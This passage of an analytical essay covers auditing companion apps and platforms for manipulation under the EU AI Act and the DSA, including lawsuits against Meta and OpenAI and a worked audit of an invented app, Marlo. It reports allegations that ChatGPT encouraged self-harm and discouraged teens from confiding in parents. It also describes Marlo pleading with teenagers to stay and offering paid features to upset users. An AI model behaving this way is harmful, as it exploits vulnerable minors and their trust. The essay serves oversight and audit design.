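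In its early years, Facebook opened to one American college after another. In 2022, Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges before and after its arrival and found that it worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, one of the larger estimates. Even a small average change can add many cases across a population. If 10% of young people are above the threshold for a disorder and everyone's symptoms worsen by this amount, the share rises to about 11.6%, or about 160,000 additional cases among 10 million people. A small average effect can also occur when a few people are severely harmed or a few susceptible users are manipulated, but it doesn't prove that such a group exists.

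These studies are also limited as evidence for the manipulation bans because they test whole platforms instead of techniques. Facebook had no algorithmic feed when it was spreading from college to college, so a recommender system can't have caused the harm that Braghieri and colleagues found. Leaving Instagram removes autoplay, but it also removes friends' messages and photos. The European Commission states in its guidelines that addictive AI systems may cause anxiety, depression and eating disorders in young users, and cites a 2020 meta-analysis on social media and depressive symptoms. That analysis found a correlation of about 0.11, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in symptoms. An authority that relied on it alone would have a weak case against any particular feature.

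### What lawsuits have revealed and decided

Companies can study their own features much more closely, and lawsuits have made some of this research public. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters on court filings about a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen. According to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, and the plaintiffs accused it of suppressing evidence of harm. Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed.

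Meta's objection is reasonable, since people who know they have given up Facebook may report feeling better because they expect to. The study would still help an auditor show that Meta could have foreseen the harm. Lawyers pick such documents from a much larger collection, so the auditor should request the full study, including the questionnaires and any internal criticism of the method.

Two American courts have gone further and found against the platforms. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge upheld the verdict in June, and Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts the award at $6 million. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that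 found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta has appealed and disputes that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being.

In California, a plaintiff who sues for negligence must show that the company's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm, though not necessarily the only one. Population averages would rarely be enough to show this. If a platform raises the share of young people with a disorder from 10% to 11.6%, it accounts for only about one in seven cases, so a plaintiff needs evidence from her own life. The verdict is therefore a finding about one woman and does not measure the risk to other users.

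The New Mexico case was about the state's children in general. A jury awarded $375 million after finding that Meta had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused (Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*). In August, a judge ruled that Meta had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention (ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026)).

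Other cases ended before any verdict. On 26 August, about a week into a federal trial, Meta agreed to pay up to 18 billion dollars to settle nearly every state's claims that it deliberately designed features that addict children. The Free Speech Center's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026) notes that the deal needed court approval and quotes Meta as saying it was building on its "longstanding efforts" to support teenagers. In the autumn, two young plaintiffs in a second Los Angeles trial settled with Meta, TikTok and YouTube, and then with Snap after jury selection had begun (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)). Auditors shouldn't cite a settlement as proof of harm, because it shows what a company was willing to pay to end a case.

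The settlement with the states could nevertheless produce useful evidence. Meta agreed to impose two-hour daily limits that only a parent can lift and to stop sending push notifications during school hours. An independent auditor will assess how well these measures work. If Meta introduced them at different times in different states, the auditor could compare teenagers' sleep and symptoms before and after each change. This would test the effects of particular features, which the experiments on leaving a platform can't do.

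### The cases against OpenAI

The claims against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued it under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. Florida had already sued in June, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

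OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That figure could be accurate and still give little information about the teenagers most at risk. If 1% of teenagers used ChatGPT for five hours a day and the rest for 12 minutes, the average would be just under 15 minutes.

In one of the private suits, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025 at 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It replied in court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

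Both accounts of the messages could be accurate. A full log would show whether ChatGPT stopped advising him to seek help at some point and how he responded to each kind of reply, but not whether he would have survived without ChatGPT.

The states may not have to prove anything so difficult. They might win under consumer protection law by showing that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety, much as the New Mexico jury found that Meta had concealed harm. Showing this would not be enough for a case under the manipulation bans.

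### Slow harm and outside causes

Some harms build up too slowly for ordinary tests to detect. If a companion app led 0.1% of its users to drop out of school each month, a one-month trial with 1,000 users would produce about one case on average, too few to distinguish from chance. After two years, the app would have led about 2.4% of its users to drop out.

According to the European Commission's guidelines, a system's capacity to distort behaviour does not depend on when the harm appears, for example with addiction-like behaviour, as long as the harm is reasonably likely. An auditor can therefore measure earlier steps, such as lost sleep, fewer meetings with friends and failed attempts to quit. Each step needs its own link to serious harm. Research linking chronic sleep loss to depression could support a case about an app that cuts teenagers' sleep by two hours a night, but not one about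 an app that cuts it by five minutes.

A company will usually point to other causes, as OpenAI did in the Raine case, and rely on the guidelines' exclusion of outside factors. But the Commission's example of such a factor, a change in a user's personal life, concerns events that are "not known and beyond their interactions with the system". If a user tells a companion app that his wife has died, the provider can hardly argue that the death was unknown.

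A provider can also foresee that some users will be in crisis without knowing which ones. Since October 2025, OpenAI has had its own estimate of how many users are in crisis each week. A pre-existing illness may weaken the claim that a chatbot caused a crisis, but it can also make the harm more severe and easier to foresee.

### How likely is "reasonably likely"?

The words "reasonably likely" mean that an auditor doesn't have to wait for an injury and only has to show that the link to the harm is plausible by objective technical and scientific criteria. An auditor could combine evidence from several sources to show this. For example, an experiment might show that an AI system's pleas to stay lengthen late-night conversations, a cohort study might link these conversations to depression, and an internal document might show that the company had seen the same pattern.

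A chain of evidence from changed behaviour to harm can mislead if its studies cover different people or different amounts of change. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative replies to a goodbye kept adults talking for a few more messages. A study of teenagers who lose hours of sleep every night describes a much larger change in a different group. To link the two findings, the auditor would need evidence that the app keeps teenagers awake for that long.

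The guidelines don't give a percentage for "reasonably likely", and it matters whether the likelihood refers to one user or to all of them. Suppose a technique seriously injures one user in 100,000 each year. Harm to any single user is very unlikely, but among 100 million users the technique would injure about 1,000 people a year, so at least one injury would be practically certain. A company could object that by this reasoning every popular product, such as a kettle or a bicycle, is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

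This objection is fair when the injuries are spread randomly among users, but much weaker when the provider could have identified the people at risk. If the 1,000 injuries all occur among 20,000 users whose messages show they are dependent on the app, the yearly risk in that group is 5%. Most people would probably call that reasonably likely, particularly if the users are children. The provider could also reduce the risk by changing how the app treats those 20,000 users.

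## A complete audit worked through from claim to opinion

Auditors can rarely test everything an app might do to its users, so they have to choose which suspicions to test and how. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) proposes a method with four steps: plan the audit, define risk scenarios, develop measurements and evaluate the results. The method was designed for the DSA's systemic risks, but it also suits the manipulation bans, whose terms are just as broad.

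Planning involves learning how the product works and earns money, and deciding who takes part. The auditor then describes each risk scenario by naming the people affected, their relevant characteristics, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the impact on society. In one example, TikTok's For You feed shows too many videos about self-harm to a young adult in a personal crisis, which might worsen the mental health crisis among young adults.

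This usually produces more scenarios than anyone can test. Meßmer and Degeling give each one high or normal priority, depending on how many people it affects and whether the harm can be undone. They reject the common practice of multiplying probability by severity because they consider such numbers too subjective. The auditor then ranks possible measurements by how much of the scenario they could detect and how difficult they would be.

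Meßmer and Degeling include simulated users among their measurements, so Solarova and colleagues are only partly fair when they object that this method still relies on conventional techniques such as code review and document analysis. But they make a good case for adding behavioural tests to official audits, because an auditor can use them to follow a live system for weeks and to compare several platforms on the same test.

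### An invented companion app

This case is invented, including the company, thresholds and results. Marlo is a companion app with 200,000 EU users aged 13 to 17. Parents complain that it keeps their children up at night and pushes paid features on them when they are upset. Marlo's maker trained the app's model itself, so the AI Office supervises the app and appoints a university team to audit it.

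The team has no contract with the company, so this is a third-party audit as Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues define the term in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (2024). They also criticise the AI Act for giving researchers and civil society no access to data. This team gets access only through the AI Office.

The team writes down two claims:

- **Leaving:** Marlo answers goodbyes from users under 18 with emotional pleas to stay. The pleas lead more of them to use the app after midnight on school nights, and they lose enough sleep to seriously damage their health.
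- **Paying:** When users under 18 say they are upset, Marlo offers them paid features. The offers lead substantially more of them to pay, and they suffer significant financial harm.

Either claim could be false. Marlo might never plead with anyone, or its pleas might not keep anyone awake. "Marlo is designed to be addictive" would be a much worse claim to test, because hardly any result would contradict it.

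### Fixing the thresholds

Before collecting data, the team decides how large each result must be to count, so that it cannot choose thresholds to fit the results. Because the law provides no numbers, the team consults paediatricians and consumer lawyers and publishes its reasons. Other experts might still choose different thresholds.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs DSA audits, has a similar rule. Before they begin, auditors must design their tests and set a "materiality threshold", the point at which a deviation would affect their conclusions. They must also report any later changes to their methods.

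The regulation directs auditors to base their criteria on information from the company, including its own benchmarks. Holznagel (2025) warns in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that auditors may end up checking whether a company complies with its own interpretation of the law. Facebook, for example, counted users as "frequently" posting illegal content only after seven violations in a year. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. The Marlo team therefore sets its thresholds without the company's involvement.

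### Testing the claim about leaving

The table shows the tests for each legal condition, with 95% margins of error. The team considers a condition met if the whole confidence interval lies on the incriminating side of the threshold, not met if the whole interval lies on the other side, and unsettled otherwise.

| Legal condition | Test and access | Comparison | Threshold fixed in advance | Result |
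|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system on the EU market | Record the provider and version; public interface | Version at the start and end of the tests | Same version throughout | Met |
| Technique, and exploitation of age | 400 simulated users say goodbye; public interface | 200 users aged 15 and 200 aged 25 | Pleas to over 10% of teenagers, and over 5 points more often than to adults | 42% and 24%, a gap of 18 ± 9 points: met |
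| Material distortion | Past A/B test on 40,000 teenagers; company data | Random half who got plain goodbyes | Over 5 points more teenagers regularly using the app after midnight | 24% and 17%, a gap of 7 ± 0.8 points: met |
| Impaired informed decision, for Article 5(1)(a) only | 400 teenage users may switch the pleas off; volunteers and company help | Random half who first learn how the pleas work | Over 5 points more of the informed half switch them off | 52% and 34%, a gap of 18 ± 10 points: met |
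| Significant harm | Eight-week sleep trial with 120 teenagers; volunteers and company help | Random half whose app stops pleading | Over 30 minutes of sleep lost per school night | 18 ± 21 minutes: unsettled |
| Foreseeability and safeguards | Internal documents, and 100 late-night sessions with simulated users | What the company knew and promised | Prior warning, and a bedtime reminder that works less than 90% of the time | Warning found; reminder worked in 61 ± 10%: met |

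The A/B test was randomised, so it shows that the pleas caused the rise in late-night use. The evidence that late-night use causes harm depends on the sleep trial, so that part of the causal link is unsettled too.

The simulated teenagers and adults differed only in age. The company's logs show pleas after 39% of real teenagers' goodbyes, close to the 42% in the test, so Marlo probably didn't treat the simulated users differently from real ones.

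Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require a manipulative technique or an impaired decision, but the team tests for both in case the AI Office decides that the pleas don't exploit the users' age. The informed half learned that the pleas were an automatic feature that lengthened sessions. They were more willing to switch the pleas off, which suggests that the others had not made an informed decision.

The sleep trial is the weak point. The team wanted 200 teenagers in each group, but many parents refused consent and only 60 per group finished. Teenagers' average sleep had a standard deviation of about 60 minutes, so the margin of error is 1.96 × 60 × √(2/60), or about 21 minutes. The pleas may have reduced the average teenager's sleep by as much as 39 minutes a night, or not at all.

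With 200 per group, the margin would have been about 12 minutes. An average loss of 18 minutes would then have fallen just short of the threshold and failed the condition, while a loss of 45 minutes would have met it.

### From results to an opinion

A breach requires all the conditions of at least one ban to hold at once, which leads to three possible opinions:

- **Breach indicated:** every condition of at least one ban is met. The word "indicated" is deliberate, because only an authority or a court can decide that a company broke the law.
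- **No breach found within stated limits:** at least one necessary condition of each ban failed its test.
- **No opinion possible:** no ban has all its conditions met, and at least one ban has an unsettled condition but no failed one.

The team reports that it cannot form an opinion on the claim about leaving. It still publishes what it established, including that the pleas increased late-night use. The AI Office could pay for a larger sleep trial, or pass the results to a consumer authority, which might not need proof of significant harm.

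Requiring every condition to be met makes it hard to establish a breach. If four independent tests each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, all four will succeed only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If each test has a 95% chance, all four will succeed 81% of the time, but the samples have to be about two-thirds larger. An auditor who plans each test separately could easily overlook this.

The claim about paying has a clearer outcome. Marlo offered paid features to 35% of simulated teenagers who said they were upset and to 12% of those who didn't, so the parents were right about the offers. But the company had once switched the offers off for six weeks for 12,000 of 24,000 teenagers, chosen at random. During the test, 6.1% of those who could still receive offers paid for a feature, compared with 5.9% of the others. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.6,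 and the team had set the threshold for material distortion at 2 points. The material distortion condition is therefore not met under either ban, so the opinion is "no breach found within stated limits".

### Why the limits belong in the opinion

The team should state the smallest effect its test could reliably have detected. By the rule for sample sizes, 12,000 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 0.9 percentage points. With 300 per group, the smallest rise the test could reliably have detected is from 6% to about 13%, so the offers could have increased the number of paying teenagers by half without the auditor noticing. The auditor might report "We found no significant difference" after either test, but only the larger test would be good evidence that the offers had little effect.

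The opinion on paying might therefore read: "Over six weeks in spring 2026, the offers Marlo made to users who were upset and registered as aged 13 to 17 did not raise the share who paid by 2 percentage points or more. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.9 points. It did not cover minors registered as adults." The confidence interval extends to 0.8 points, so the audit has not ruled out that the offers led as many as 1,600 of Marlo's 200,000 teenagers to pay, and these could be the most dependent users.

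Some official opinions have had much larger gaps. EY reached positive conclusions about YouTube but said that it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel calls this a white flag, and found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn.

### Assurance and conclusions under the DSA

The DSA's audit regulation requires "reasonable assurance", which means a high but not absolute level of confidence based on sufficient and appropriate evidence. ISAE 3000, the standard the first DSA auditors followed, also has a lower level called limited assurance, which is not enough for a DSA audit. At that level, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing suggested a problem.

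For each duty, the conclusion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" means the company complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance must explain why.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, which helps explain why two published figures seem to conflict. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in KPMG's magazine Compact, reports that 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion in the audits published in late 2025 and only two did better. KPMG (2026) put the share of negative results at 6%, down from 11% the year before, presumably because it counted conclusions on individual duties.

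Failing one DSA duty is enough for a negative opinion, but a company breaches a manipulation ban only if all of that ban's conditions are met. The team should publish the result for every condition, because a reader who saw only "no breach found" would not learn that Marlo targets upset teenagers with offers.

Auditors can also misuse the option of giving no opinion. EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the European Commission was investigating them, although EY said Meta had cooperated fully. Holznagel argues that the law does not allow this and that auditors should be especially thorough where regulators suspect a problem.

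The consulting firm FTI, which audited X, examined duties that were under investigation and reported shortcomings. According to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X was the only company to receive negative opinions on systemic risk in the first round, while four companies under investigation received no opinion. X may have complied less well than the others, but its auditor was also willing to examine duties under investigation.

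### Choosing the auditor and announcing the tests

The AI Office chose and paid the Marlo team, which removes the auditors' most obvious reason to please the company. If public money is short, companies could pay into a fund from which an authority hires auditors. Auditors paid directly by a company can still reach unfavourable conclusions about it, as KPMG did with TikTok and FTI did with Pornhub. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row and rejected its reasons for refusing site-wide age verification (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

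The company should know that an audit is happening, but not which accounts belong to the auditor or when they are active. Otherwise it could make Marlo plead less for a few weeks. The European Commission allows DSA auditors to test live systems, including by scraping and adversarial testing, and treats errors in a company's test environment as possible misstatements. The audit team runs its simulated users without warning before it asks for the company's help with the sleep trial. If the company then supplies a test version that pleads with only 10% of teenagers, the team will know that the version doesn't match the public app.

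### Repeating tests after updates

Under the DSA's audit regulation, some platforms may need audits more than once a year, but a companion app can change far more often. Solarova and colleagues note that TikTok features that explained recommendations, which an earlier study had examined, had disappeared by the time of their own paper. Every audit opinion should therefore name the version tested.

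The whole Marlo audit would be too slow to repeat after each update, but the goodbye test is quick. The team could repeat it whenever the company changes the model, its standing instructions or its memory, and once a month in case the company doesn't announce a change. If 50 simulated teenagers say goodbye after an update and none receives a plea, the true rate of pleas is probably below about 6%.

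The company might also remove the phrases the auditor counts but keep pressuring users in other ways. Meßmer and Degeling describe how a platform could ban certain self-harm hashtags, and a test that searched for those hashtags would then show an improvement even if users had switched to others. Marlo could replace "Please don't go" with a crying avatar. In the repeat test, the auditor should therefore save the screen as well as the text, and check the logs to see whether teenagers now leave when they say goodbye.

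### What to publish and how to protect minors

DSA platforms must publish an audit report within three months of the audit's completion, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Meßmer and Degeling recommend publishing enough material for others to reproduce the audit, including the measurements the auditor considered and the reasons for choosing between them. But if the team publishes its simulated users' exact messages, the company can train Marlo to recognise them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the claims, thresholds, sample sizes and results immediately, give the messages to the AI Office, and make them public once the team has replaced them with new ones.

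Starting with simulated users makes sense because those tests need no children's data. For the A/B test, the team can run its analysis on the company's servers and take away only totals. Both the teenagers and their parents must consent to the sleep trial. The parents should not see the conversations, and the team should see them only if a test requires it. The team also needs a plan for what to do if it learns that a participant is in danger.

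These protections can affect the result. Teenagers who hide their use of Marlo from their parents are unlikely to ask them to sign a consent form, and they may also lose the most sleep. The team should report how many families refused and compare the participants' late-night use with that of all teenage users.

### The burden and trade secrets

Companies can object that such an audit costs too much and exposes trade secrets. The concern about cost is reasonable, especially for a start-up with ten employees. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months rerunning older TikTok audits, even without company data or a clinical trial. Solarova and colleagues propose a 20-day profiling test that would run automatically, but someone would first have to write the software.

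Auditors can limit the burden by working in stages. If Marlo had pleaded with 2% of the simulated teenagers, the team could have stopped investigating the first claim after the goodbye test, which requires nothing from the company. Only a positive result would justify a request for internal data, and only evidence of changed behaviour would justify a sleep trial. The DSA's audit regulation lets auditors use samples to keep the work proportionate, provided they justify the sample size. The objection is weak for the largest companies, which already run experiments on far more people than any auditor would.

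Trade secrets are a better reason to limit what the auditor publishes than to refuse an audit. Holznagel makes this point about the DSA, which lets companies remove sensitive information from the public report but doesn't let auditors skip the related duty. An auditor may not need the code, which is often the most closely guarded secret. Meßmer and Degeling point out that code changes constantly and can't show by itself how people use a platform. The Marlo team reached its results without reading any code, though it did need the A/B tests. The company could fairly ask the team to publish the percentages without revealing the other features tested at the same time.
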